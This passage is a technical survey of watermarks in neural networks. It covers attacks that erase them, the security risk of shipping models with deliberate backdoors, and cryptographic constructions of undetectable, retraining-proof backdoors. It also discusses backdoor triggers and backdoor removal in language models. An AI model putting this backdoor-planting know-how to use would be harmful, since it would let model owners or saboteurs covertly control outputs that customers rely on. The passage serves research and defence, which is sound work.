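| Method | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Extra training | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | −0.5 to +0.7 against unmarked networks | A second round after normal training | 30 relabelled training photographs |
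| Min-max training | −0.1 to −0.4 on CIFAR-10 and −1.1 to −3.0 on the ImageNet subset, against ordinary marking | Roughly three times the computation per update | About 400 triggers on CIFAR-10 |
| Certified marks | Within 0.2 of ordinary marking on CIFAR-10, in Gan and colleagues' tests | Gradients at several noise levels | Only the triggers |
| Entangled marks | −0.1 to −3.3 against ordinary marking | Extra batches, with distances between all pairs of examples | Outside pictures for some networks |
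| Margin-based marks | −34.5 to +3.7 against unmarked networks, in rivals' tests | A search around the triggers before each update | Relabelled training photographs |
| *DeepTracer* | −1.8 to +0.3 against unmarked networks | A second 100-pass phase, an unmarked network and an extracted copy | Query pictures for the extraction |
| *SEW* | −0.1 to −0.2 against the same mark without noisy patterns | 1.5% more time per pass | 100 noisy triggers |

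*DeepTracer* requires an unmarked network, which could be the greatest expense for a large model because it takes a second full training run. But the owner could also use that network in a dispute if a judge asked for an unmarked model, as Lee and colleagues propose.

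## What survives when the model is changed

Watermark designers usually test their own schemes, but in 2021 two groups, Lukas and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, tested other people's. Each group marked networks with eleven schemes and tried to erase the marks.

Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, eight that work by query and three that need access to the weights. They counted a mark as removed if recall fell below a level that about 5% of unmarked models would reach, while the thief's model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. No scheme survived every attack. A combination of two training techniques removed every mark on both datasets, which no single attack did. On CIFAR-10, a thief who chose the best attack for each scheme lost less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was about three points for entangled marks and at most two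 for the others.

Lee and colleagues used 55 marked models across five datasets. Their thief had half of the official test pictures, plus pictures from a different dataset, which the marked model had labelled.

### Fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning by a thief who knew nothing about the scheme reduced recall to below 10% in 19 of the 55 models and below 80% in 36. These counts exclude models that lost more than five points of accuracy. The table shows recall after fine-tuning for some of the schemes and includes those models.

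| Scheme | Digits | Road signs | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Noise on photographs, one label | 6% | 84% | 99% | 0.4% | 94% |
| Abstract pictures, random labels | 51% | 51% | 60% | 100% | 26% |
| Printed pattern, one label | 57% | 0.4% | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| Exponential weighting | 6% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

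Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures never shows the network a trigger, so planted answers fade only as a side effect. How much they fade depends on what the triggers share with those pictures. Exponential weighting was designed to withstand retraining, but its triggers are ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Fine-tuning teaches the network the right labels for similar photographs, which works against the planted labels. A trigger from outside the task shares few features with the new data, so its planted answer is more likely to survive.

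Lee and colleagues also measured how much they had to alter a trigger's pixels before the network's prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, the two most durable designs needed larger changes than the two most fragile ones, so their triggers lay further from the borders between classes. The researchers also credit the shared label for these designs' durability.

The learning rate probably explains some of the spread in the abstract-picture row. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the Tiny ImageNet model, which kept every planted answer, at a fifth of the rate they used for CIFAR-100. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison is rough. Adi and colleagues also used a low rate in their tests, where marks added from scratch barely faded.

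In 2025 Ngo and colleagues found similar results when they compared five ways of embedding a watermark in CIFAR-10 classifiers, including entangled, certified and min-max training. When they fine-tuned the classifiers for 50 epochs at three learning rates, recall fell under all five methods. None was consistently best across trigger types, labels and learning rates.

In 2026, Poursiami and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with small conventional networks, which kept at least 49.7 of 50 planted answers on average. The thief fine-tuned them on a dataset about 28% as large as the owner's, which slightly improved accuracy. The result may not carry over to large models, because these networks were shallow, the tasks were fairly easy, and the triggers were made of geometric patterns or random numbers.

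Their lightweight classifiers show that the method of adaptation matters as well as the data. One of them kept 47.3 of 50 answers on clothing pictures when the thief continued its normal training. When the thief instead averaged its class vectors with vectors built from fresh data, it kept 10.7 and lost five points of accuracy. Averaging did more damage because it dilutes everything in the old vectors, while continued training corrects only mistakes on the new pictures.

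Planting a second trigger set, which is also a kind of fine-tuning, did little harm to the owner's first set in the conventional networks. They kept at least 49.3 of the first set's 50 answers and learned only 19 to 32 of the second set's. The lightweight classifiers mostly learned the second set almost perfectly and lost more of the first.

### Bringing a faded mark back

Retraining on the owner's original data can restore planted answers that fine-tuning seemed to have erased. Ngo and colleagues retrained models whose watermarks had faded, making 30 passes over the original data. In models fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate, this raised recall for noise, unrelated and adversarial triggers under every embedding method, in both ResNet-18s and vision transformers. Some models recovered all their planted answers.

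Recovery was less reliable after fine-tuning at higher learning rates, which move the weights further. In those tests, recall on unrelated pictures swung between low and high values from one pass to the next. Vision transformers with min-max training still recovered at every rate.

Those swings would cause trouble in a dispute, because an owner who could choose when to stop the retraining would stop at the highest count and inflate the evidence. The judge should fix the number of passes beforehand and retrain several unmarked models in the same way. Ngo and colleagues argue that only a model that once carried the mark will recover it, and retraining the unmarked models would test that claim.

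A licensed customer could also try to slow the watermark's fading by mixing some of the owner's original data into its fine-tuning. When one batch of the owner's data followed every two of the customer's, ResNet-18s kept more of their noise and unrelated triggers, and entangled watermarks benefited most. Vision transformers did not benefit, and some lost their watermarks faster.

### Pruning

Pruning is more likely to remove the mark when the planted answers rely heavily on the weights or neurons that matter least for the real task. A network may store these answers in neurons that ordinary pictures rarely activate, and a thief who looks for idle neurons will then find the ones that hold the mark.

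In their plain pruning test, Lee and colleagues pruned only fully connected layers. A ResNet has only one, at the end, so nearly all of the network was left alone. Recall fell below 80% in only seven of the 55 models, and the abstract pictures kept 100% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues had pruned a CIFAR-10 network in 2018 and found no trace of the same scheme's watermark. Both groups called their test pruning, so a reader who saw only one of the results would be misled.

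*ArmSSL* (2026) reports its designers' own tests on image encoders. The evidence of copying hardly changed until they had pruned 40% of the network. Pruning 99% of it reduced accuracy on the real task to between 10% and 25%, so the model had little value left to protect.

### Owner and attacker as players in a game

*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats an attacker's decision about how much to prune as part of a game against the model's owner. The owner moves first and chooses how many neurons carry the mark, how complex the trigger is and how many trigger examples to train on. The attacker sees the finished model but not the trigger, and because of this information asymmetry has to estimate which neurons to delete.

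If the attacker deletes a share k of the neurons, the model assumes that

recall afterwards ≤ R · exp(−ak) + r

where R is the original recall and r is a remainder that the attacker can't reach without knowing the trigger. The rate a is larger when fewer neurons carry the mark, when the trigger is simple, and when the attacker spends more effort on locating it. Deleting neurons also costs the attacker accuracy (α per unit) and work (c per unit). If β is the value the attacker places on lowering recall, the net gain is

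βR(1 − exp(−ak)) − (α + c)k

The gain is greatest where one more deletion is worth exactly what it costs:

k* = (1/a) · ln(βRa / (α + c))

If βRa is smaller than α + c, even the first deletion harms the attacker more than it helps, so the attacker should leave the model unchanged.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a small patch as its trigger. Deleting 5% of the neurons lowered recall from 90.4% to 85.0% and accuracy from 79.5% to 78.9%. Their formula gives a best share of 2.07%, and they report an observed best of 2.00%. That close match is hard to reconcile with their layer-by-layer results, where the formula gives 50% and the observed best is 3% for six of the twelve parts of the network they examined.

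The larger problem is the goal assumed for the attacker. At the supposed optimum, the model still gives about 88% of the planted answers, which is enough for any owner to prove their claim. A two-point reduction doesn't help a real thief, who needs to get below the threshold for proving ownership. The fitted curve can't be used to estimate how much pruning that takes, because when extended to k = 1, it predicts 26% recall even with all of the neurons in question deleted.

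The paper also concludes that sparser marks last longer, but its experiments didn't vary the number of neurons, and its own assumptions imply the opposite. Under them, concentrating a mark in fewer neurons increases *a* and makes recall fall faster. Weighing a thief's costs is a sound idea, but this version gives an owner little practical guidance.

### Rounding the weights

Companies routinely quantise models, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make them cheaper to run. A watermark therefore has to survive quantisation even when nobody is trying to remove it.

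A rough calculation suggests when rounding the weights to save storage could damage a watermark. If the weights follow a bell curve and the storage levels are evenly spaced across four standard deviations on either side, rounding to eight bits moves the weights by about 0.9% of the weight vector's overall length, and rounding to four bits moves them by about 15%. The fine-tuning that erased most of the planted answers in Gan and colleagues' tests moved them by 14%. But rounding errors point in no particular direction, so they should do less damage than training that moves the weights equally far. Eight-bit storage therefore looks safe, while four-bit storage needs testing. Modern methods use better-chosen levels and move the weights less.

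There is little direct evidence on whether these watermarks survive weight quantisation. Lukas and colleagues included it among their attacks but did not single it out as effective. An owner can easily test a particular model before release by rounding its weights and counting how many trigger inputs still get their assigned labels.

Poursiami and colleagues tested small errors from a different source. They ran a watermarked lightweight classifier on a programmable chip, then lowered the voltage and raised the clock speed until the arithmetic began to fail. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, and matches with the planted answers fell from 50 to 31, still far above the 14 required at the 0.1% level. At a higher clock speed, matches fell to about six, but accuracy fell to 21%. The classifier stores its planted answers in the same vectors as its ordinary knowledge, so random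 faults damaged both.

### Moving to a new task

The independent tests provide the least evidence about a change that honest customers often make, which is fine-tuning the model for another domain and replacing its last layers. Lee, Lukas, Ngo and Poursiami and their colleagues all kept the original classes. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that real fine-tuning often involves this change, but they did not test it.

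A black-box test can't rely on the old labels without the original output layer, which Adi and colleagues had to reattach. *ArmSSL* doesn't need the original classes because it compares how a classifier built on a stolen encoder responds to matched pairs of inputs. The p-value stayed well below 0.05 after its designers fine-tuned every layer for a new task. This is encouraging, but 0.05 is a lenient threshold for an accusation, and the designers ran the test themselves.

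### Model extraction

An extracted copy can learn the planted answers only from the answers the thief collects from the original model. Lukas and colleagues found that extraction was the most effective kind of attack overall. When the thief queried the model with ordinary task pictures, the copies lost the abstract-picture watermark and all three IBM watermarks on both datasets.

A copied model can lose the watermark and still closely match the original. Poursiami and colleagues copied a conventional digit classifier, and the copy agreed with the original on 98.5% of test pictures but gave only 5 of the 50 planted answers.

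A watermark can carry over to a stolen copy when the thief queries the model with pictures from outside its task. When Lee and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 model using many such pictures, the copy gave the planted answers for 95% of the unrelated-picture triggers and 24% of the abstract ones. Lukas and colleagues also tried queries drawn entirely from another dataset. Almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet the copies were too inaccurate to be useful. Outside pictures presumably reach behaviour that ordinary queries miss, including the network's responses to out-of-distribution triggers. A thief with good task data therefore gets a more accurate copy that is less likely to keep the watermark.

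How the owner trained the mark also affects whether it survives. Ngo and colleagues extracted their models using the original training pictures and the chosen classes alone. All the triggers shared the label "airplane".

| Embedding method | House numbers, ResNet-18 | Noise, ResNet-18 | House numbers, vision transformer | Noise, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18% | 0% | 27.5% | 4.5% |
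| Certified | 30.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 30% |
| Min-max | 40.5% | 0% | 96.5% | 47% |
| Entangled | 69% | 65.5% | – | – |

Entangled marks did best in the ResNet-18s, as they were designed to, but those networks were about 82% accurate, compared with 88% for an unmarked one. The transformer figures are surprising because min-max training protects only the area around the original weights. These figures also need to be checked against independent transformers, because the triggers share a label.

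Entangled marks also show how fragile such findings are. In Lukas and colleagues' tests, the marks survived extraction into a fresh network of the same design on both datasets, but not extraction into a network already trained on other pictures. Lukas and colleagues call the second attack transfer learning, though the task stays the same. They suggest that the mark sits in simple, low-level features, which a pretrained network already has and doesn't learn again from the marked model. They write that this attack removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but their summary table shows that one survived: DAWN, which plants its wrong answers in the model's responses to customers.

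In Lee and colleagues' setup, the entangled CIFAR-10 model gave only 15.5% of its planted answers before any attack, while an extracted copy gave 52%. The copy probably didn't inherit all of that from the original, so part of the 52% may just reflect how the copy happened to classify pictures with a patch.

The computing needed to extract a model is cheap, at least for classifiers, although Qiu and colleagues considered extraction too costly for most thieves. Lukas and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training an ImageNet model from scratch cost $43, and that extracting one starting from a pretrained model cost about $10. The main obstacle is data, since a successful attack needed at least 500,000 unlabelled pictures for ImageNet, though only about 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

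### Why designers and outside testers disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the designers chose to test. Lee and colleagues listed six attacks that already existed when the schemes came out. Ten of the eleven original papers reported tests of three or fewer, and only the paper on entangled marks included extraction. Six of the schemes also failed against attacks that their designers had reported they survived, because Lee and colleagues used stronger settings.

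Designers also tend to assume that an opponent doesn't know the scheme. Lee and colleagues told their opponent how the owner makes triggers, but didn't supply the triggers. The opponent could then produce rough substitutes and train the model to forget them. On CIFAR-10, when the triggers were unrelated pictures, recall fell to 17%, compared with 99% after plain fine-tuning. This knowledge helped only when the substitutes were good. They were poor for printed patterns on road signs, and the model kept 54% of its planted answers, compared with 0.4% after plain fine-tuning.

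Whether a watermark counts as surviving can also depend on how much accuracy the attacker is allowed to lose. Both 2021 studies allowed five percentage points. If a thief would accept a loss of no more than two, the entangled watermark on ImageNet would count as surviving, because the best attack on it lowered accuracy by three. Removal generally lowered accuracy more on tasks with many classes, so a scheme tested only on digits and CIFAR-10 can look weaker than it would on a task with more classes.

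The studies also used different thresholds for deciding when a mark is broken. Lee and colleagues' summary counts a mark as broken when recall falls below 80%, while Lukas and colleagues required only 15% for abstract pictures on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues' finding that every scheme fails is therefore more damaging, because it means recall fell nearly to the level of an unmarked model. Many of the marks that Lee and colleagues count as broken could still prove that a model was stolen.

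### What 20% or 60% still proves

How strongly a partial match supports an ownership claim depends on the labels and the number of classes. For 100 triggers with random labels, the table gives the chance that an independent model matches at least as many.

| Recall | Ten classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 60% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁹³ |

The abstract pictures' 26% recall on CIFAR-100 is still strong evidence of ownership, though it is far below the 93% for unrelated pictures. With random labels, the chance of 26 matches is about 3 in 10²⁹. The 24 matches in the extracted CIFAR-10 copy have a p-value of about 1 in 25,000, which is low enough to support a claim against a single suspect but not a search through thousands of services.

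No such calculation supports the 93% for unrelated pictures, because those pictures share one label. Lee and colleagues recommend a single label because it lasts longer, which is reasonable advice about persistence. But a mark with random labels can lose three quarters of its answers and still provide stronger evidence than a shared-label mark that loses almost none.

### Testing persistence properly

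Lukas and colleagues recommend testing on a small dataset, one with large images and one with many classes; ImageNet can serve as both the second and the third. They also ask researchers to report how long the attack took compared with training from scratch, since a slower attack is hardly a threat, and how much data and how many true labels the attacker had.

They also let both the owner and the thief choose their settings. Suppose a thief can keep 93% accuracy after removing a weakly trained watermark, but only 89% after removing a strongly trained one. The owner would choose the strong version, so 89% is the fair result to report. Otherwise, a scheme can fail because the tester configured it badly, or pass because the tester configured the attack badly.

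Lukas and colleagues found that embedding some watermarks, including entangled ones, can make a network stop recognizing an entire class. On ImageNet, this lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, so they recommend checking accuracy separately for each class.

Lee and colleagues add that a test should include every strong attack known at the time, and an attacker who knows the scheme. A verdict of "robust" or "broken" also leaves out most of what the experiment measured. An owner could judge how strongly a surviving mark supports a claim of ownership if papers reported the number of matches, the number of triggers and classes, how the owner chose the labels, and the results for unmarked models put through the same changes.

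## The security cost of shipping a model with a deliberate backdoor

A watermark that survives fine-tuning and pruning is also a backdoor that an honest customer cannot easily remove. The owner benefits from the mark, but customers run the model, so much of the harm from a misused backdoor would fall on them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explanation as a Watermark* that a backdoor lets an attacker force particular predictions even when the model's average accuracy hasn't changed. They consider this risk a reason to give up watermarks based on planted wrong answers altogether.

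### What a leaked trigger gives away

A shared pattern is the most dangerous kind of trigger if it leaks. If a classifier labels any photograph containing the word "TEST" as "airplane", anyone who learns this can add the word to new photographs and cause the same error in every customer's copy. An owner who reveals the pattern in court to prove a claim makes this flaw in honest customers' copies public.

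Recent schemes still use such patterns. Zhang and colleagues' *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* uses the strings "##" and "ms" among its triggers for language models. Some users might activate the backdoor by accident, since "##" begins a heading in Markdown and "ms" is short for milliseconds.

A leaked list of unrelated pictures exposes much less. Someone who obtains the company's 100 abstract pictures can make the classifier call a certain swirl of colours an "automobile", but can't use the swirl to change the answer for a photograph of a bird. In Qiu and colleagues' noise tests, abstract pictures with random labels tolerated no more noise than ordinary photographs, which supports this. A single planted answer could still matter where one label grants access, such as when a door opens for any face a camera recognises as an employee's.

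The harm also depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark of beneficial backdoors in language models, includes an ownership trigger that makes a model produce a fixed phrase such as "Model by TeamX". If that trigger leaks, outsiders can do little except filter it out. Another trigger in the benchmark controls access by making a model give medical answers it otherwise withholds, so a leak would give everyone access to those answers.

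Shao and colleagues measured harm by adding the triggers, with their correct labels, to the test pictures and recalculating accuracy. With 1,024 triggers, backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers scored about ten percentage points below their ordinary accuracy. That gap comes from adding 1,024 planted errors to 10,000 test pictures, and with 100 triggers it would be about one point. The method also gives nearly the same result for a logo that works on any photograph as for a list of isolated pictures, so it is a poor measure of the risk of misuse.

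### Telling a mark from sabotage

An owner's watermark and a saboteur's backdoor both train a model to give prearranged answers to secret inputs. If a buyer finds a strange answer to a strange input, the weights don't show why someone planted it. The owner can disclose the trigger set and show that it matches an earlier commitment. This explains the answers to those inputs, but the model could still contain other backdoors.

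Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer may have no practical way to rule out a backdoor. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

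In the first construction, the company attaches a *digital signature* checker to the finished classifier. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check with a public key. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so someone without the secret key would have to forge one to find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the checker.

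The second construction hides the backdoor in the weights. It applies to a network that computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where training chooses the wᵢ and the computer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random. The dishonest company draws the gᵢ so that each gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half, for a secret vector k. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Without k, telling these gᵢ from honest random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

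*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to any training method, provided the trainer then obfuscates the network (scrambles its code without changing what it computes).

| Construction | Hidden from | Main assumption | Can an observer reuse a triggered input's secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker on any classifier | Anyone who can only send queries | One-way functions exist | No |
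| Altered random weights in a one-hidden-layer network | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Yes, by adding k to any input |
| Obfuscated network | Anyone, even with the obfuscated network | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist | No |

A buyer who checks how the company trained the model would also have to certify the random numbers used in training. In the second construction, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers.

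Retraining may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent changes nothing. The rewritten network computes the same function with one extra layer, and it corrects errors in its own weights, which makes every gradient zero. An owner could in theory protect a watermark this way, but customers couldn't fine-tune the model, and a thief could still copy the model by querying it.

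Buyers can also average the model's answers over noisy versions of each input. This neutralises backdoors that rely on input changes much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can plant one that needs larger changes. Averaging could also suppress an owner's planted answers.

These proofs rule out a general test that certifies a model as clean, but they don't show that today's image classifiers contain such backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the hidden-weight construction covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known distribution, and that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't test it on a real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the obfuscation approach far from practical. Ordinary trigger sets aren't guaranteed to stay secret, and attackers can often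 reconstruct a shared pattern.

### A signature checker as an ownership mark

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* uses the signature construction both to attack a classifier and to mark one. In the attack, the researchers hid a signed message in the lowest bits of a picture's pixels. The message included the correct label, and the checker replaced that label with another class. Accuracy on these pictures fell from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. Placing the same data in the wrong pixels had no effect.

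To make the watermark, the researchers used a secret key to compute a label for each of 100 handwritten digits. The owner signs each digit and gives an auditor the digits, labels and signatures. The marked models gave all 100 labels when the signatures were included, but without them matched only 14 on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, which is about what chance would produce. Accuracy on the real task didn't change, because the signature checker is separate from the network.

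The two versions have nearly the same structure, so an inspector who found a signature checker couldn't tell from it what its maker intended. The scheme limits the damage from a leak, since someone who sees all 100 signed digits still can't sign another picture. But the owner can sign new pictures at any time, so customers have to trust the owner.

The proof that the mark persists through any change to the classifier assumes that the thief leaves the checker in place. This is a serious gap, because the paper's thief obtains the model through malware or an insider and could delete the checker, which is a separate component. The researchers acknowledge that their applications require black-box access and that the mark doesn't protect against extraction. The scheme therefore suits a model that stays on hardware the owner controls, where copying is least likely.

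Signature checking can also be slow. In the attack experiments, recovering a long signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running the smallest network. That signature came from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which the researchers also used for the watermark. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI reported finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet (Anthropic, 2026), but these don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, one of which derives from the Dilithium family.

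### Cleaning a model without erasing the mark

A customer who distrusts a model may try to remove any backdoors in it, and may remove the owner's watermark too. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove malicious backdoors from language models while keeping the watermark.

One way to test whether a model has a backdoor is to train it on a new, artificial one. Models that already contain backdoors start with a lower error on the new backdoor than a clean model does. The gap was similar whether the model had one backdoor or nine. An owner's watermark is also a backdoor, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the watermark alone would make an honest model look compromised.

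To clean the model, the defender first trains it on extra, harmless question-and-answer data, then makes it forget that data while continuing to train it on ordinary data. Rachapudi and colleagues found that forgetting the extra data also removed most of the malicious responses. Their first method of forgetting, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the error on the extra data. It removed both the backdoors and the watermark.

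Their second method changes how the model represents the extra data. If h₀ is the average internal representation before forgetting and h is the current one, training reduces

1 − cos(h, −h₀)

This quantity starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation points in the opposite direction. The researchers argue that it changes the weights more gently than gradient ascent because it can't exceed 2, while gradient ascent has no such limit. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and includes three earlier defences. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

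| Defence | Malicious triggers that still work | Perplexity | Watermark verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 5.73 | Yes |
| *BackFlush*, gradient ascent | 1.4% | 10.52 | No |
| *BackFlush*, rotation | 1.0% | 6.39 | Yes |
| Locphylax | 13.3% | 10.59 | Yes |
| BEEAR | 30.5% | 10.58 | Yes |
| Model merging | 20.2% | 15.12 | No |

Across three language models, five of the seven earlier defences erased the watermark. The other two kept it but left 13% to 33% of the malicious triggers working. A thief can also choose among these defences, and would prefer one that erases the watermark.

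The evidence that rotation preserves watermarks is thin. Rachapudi and colleagues report only whether verification passed, without naming the watermarking scheme or giving the number of matches, so a badly weakened watermark could look the same as an intact one. They also describe watermarks and malicious backdoors as using the same mechanism, which makes it unclear why rotation should remove the backdoor and spare the watermark. If the reason lies in how the owner embedded the watermark, an attacker could embed a malicious response in the same way, and rotation might spare that too, but they didn't test this case.

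### Combining a trigger set with other protections

Owners can argue that a small list of unrelated pictures with random labels adds little risk, because a leak would expose only the model's answers to those pictures. Adi and colleagues' marked networks also lost less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, though customers may need more from a model than accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined a watermark of 100 randomly labeled triggers from outside the task with differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, and separately with adversarial training. They repeated each combination ten times and trained more than 1,000 models in all.

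| Task | Trigger recall, ordinary → private training | Accuracy on adversarial examples, unmarked → marked |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% → 36% | 95% → 88% |
| Clothing pictures | 99% → 30% | 69% → 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% → 12% | 82% → 65% |

To learn a random label, the network has to make large adjustments for one unusual picture. Private training conflicts with this because it caps each example's adjustment and adds noise to prevent such memorisation. Szyller and Asokan count any fall of more than 30 points in recall as a conflict, but with random labels and ten classes, even 30 matches would be very strong evidence of copying. Twelve matches would be no evidence, since an independent model reaches that number about 30% of the time. The private CIFAR-10 models were only 38% accurate, however, and few owners would have wanted to protect them.

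Training privately on the real data and ordinarily on the triggers restored recall to 97% on digits, 99% on clothing and 67% on CIFAR-10. The weights then contain unprotected information about the triggers, but this may not matter if the trigger pictures contain nothing private.

Adversarial training left the watermark almost intact, but the watermark made the models easier to fool with adversarial examples. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled triggers create small regions of wrong answers that an attacker can reach by altering ordinary pictures. Training the triggers separately barely helped, raising accuracy on adversarial examples from 65% to 69% on CIFAR-10.

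This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a small trigger set is harmless, but it probably overstates the harm. In these experiments, the watermark alone lowered ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 82%, a far larger loss than Adi and colleagues found. It also lowered the ordinary accuracy of adversarially trained models from 88% to 78%, so part of their 17-point fall on adversarial examples occurred because the classifier was worse overall. The loss of resistance to adversarial examples matters mainly to owners who use adversarial training, because an ordinary classifier has little resistance to lose. An owner who needs that resistance should measure it before and after marking.

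### Putting the mark in the model's explanations

Shao and colleagues avoid planted errors by giving every trigger its correct label and storing the message in *feature attribution*, an estimate of how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. (*WGLE* also avoids them, by storing its message in relationships between predictions.) To read a k-bit message from an image classifier, the owner does the following:

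1. Divide the trigger picture into k parts.
2. Make a series of copies with different parts blacked out. By default there are k copies, each with one part missing.
3. Send the copies to the suspect model and record the probability it gives the correct class for each.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts these probabilities from which parts were visible.
5. Read each part's coefficient as 1 if it is zero or positive and as −1 if it is negative.

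The coefficients e come from ridge regression, a standard method that keeps them stable:

e = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹ Mᵀv

Each row of M marks the parts of one copy as visible (1) or hidden (0). The vector v lists the recorded probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method shrinks the coefficients. With the default copies and a long message, a bit is 1 roughly when hiding that part lowers the probability more than hiding an average part would. Suppose the probability of "eagle" averages 0.80 over 256 copies. A part encodes 1 if hiding it gives 0.75, and −1 if hiding it gives 0.85.

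The owner embeds a message b by fine-tuning a finished network to reduce

(error on ordinary pictures and triggers) + r · Σ max(0, ε − eᵢbᵢ)

The second term penalises a coefficient until it has the right sign and a size of at least ε, which Shao and colleagues set to 0.01. The number r sets the balance between the message and the real task. For language models, Shao and colleagues hide words instead of parts of a picture and record the average probability of the correct words.

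In tests, ResNet-18s carried embedded messages of 64 to 1,024 bits, and at least 98.9% of the bits were read correctly. With 64 bits, accuracy fell by at most 0.17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on 100 ImageNet classes. With 1,024 bits, it fell by up to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the ImageNet classes, and the losses were largest for triggers that resembled ordinary photographs. Performance fell more in GPT-2, a small language model, where a 128-bit message raised perplexity by 13% to 24%.

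More than 85% of the bits survived 20 passes of fine-tuning, and more than 90% survived pruning of up to 40% of the neurons. When an attacker embedded a second message in the ImageNet classifier, about 90% of the original bits remained, but the owner could also read about 82% of the attacker's. To settle ownership disputes in such cases, Shao and colleagues propose that owners register the model and message with a trusted third party that records the date. They didn't test model extraction.

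A chi-squared test then checks whether the extracted and registered messages are related, and a p-value below 1% counts as proof of copying. One independent image classifier was nearly flagged as a copy, with a p-value of 1.2%, but genuine 64-bit marks gave about 10⁻¹³, so the threshold could be far stricter. The test assumes that the bits are independent. This is doubtful when the message is a logo, which has large areas of one colour, and when neighbouring parts of a picture have similar effects. A random string avoids this problem, and Shao and colleagues embedded one just as successfully.

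The scheme gives weaker protection against false claims than the paper suggests. The paper's calculation that a forger has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of finding a trigger that yields a chosen k-bit message assumes that the forger picks pictures at random. Someone with the weights could instead adjust a picture gradually until its explanation yielded the message, because every step of the extraction has a usable gradient. The scheme therefore needs a dated commitment as much as an ordinary trigger set does.

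An explanation-based watermark also requires more from the suspect service than a trigger set, which needs only class names and about 100 queries. Reading 256 bits from an explanation takes 256 queries by default, and the service has to return probabilities. When Shao and colleagues used only class names, 256 queries recovered 57% of the bits, little better than guessing. They reached 94.5% with 4,096 queries, after using the same number of partly blacked-out copies in training. A service could easily notice thousands of copies of one picture with different parts missing.

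*StealthMark* applies the idea to medical segmentation. A simple detector decides whether a model's response to a trigger shows the mark, and an explanation of that decision then forms a QR code. The QR code makes the result easier to present, but the evidence of copying comes from the detector.

Owners can avoid planting a backdoor by using *dataset inference*, which checks whether a suspect model treats the owner's private training examples differently from new ones. Szyller and Asokan found that it worked alongside both private and adversarial training, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰, but it wrongly flagged innocent models trained on separate data of the same kind. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) takes a similar approach to image generators, which tend to memorise training pictures. It also compares the suspect with public models and requires a p-value below one in a million on both tests.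 That comparison may still be misleading if the public models were trained on very different pictures from those used to train an innocent suspect.

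## Image generators, text generators and pretrained encoders

An independent ten-class model has a one-in-ten chance of matching a randomly drawn label. There is no such baseline for a model that returns a picture, a paragraph or a list of numbers, because its possible outputs are too varied. The owner has to decide what to plant and how close an output must be to count as a match, then estimate how often unmarked models come that close.

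An image generator's planted answer can be far more distinctive than a class name. An independently trained generator is very unlikely to draw a particular company's QR code, so a single clear match can be stronger evidence than dozens of matching labels. But an altered copy of the marked model may draw a blurred or distorted code, so the owner needs a similarity score and a threshold that unmarked models rarely reach.

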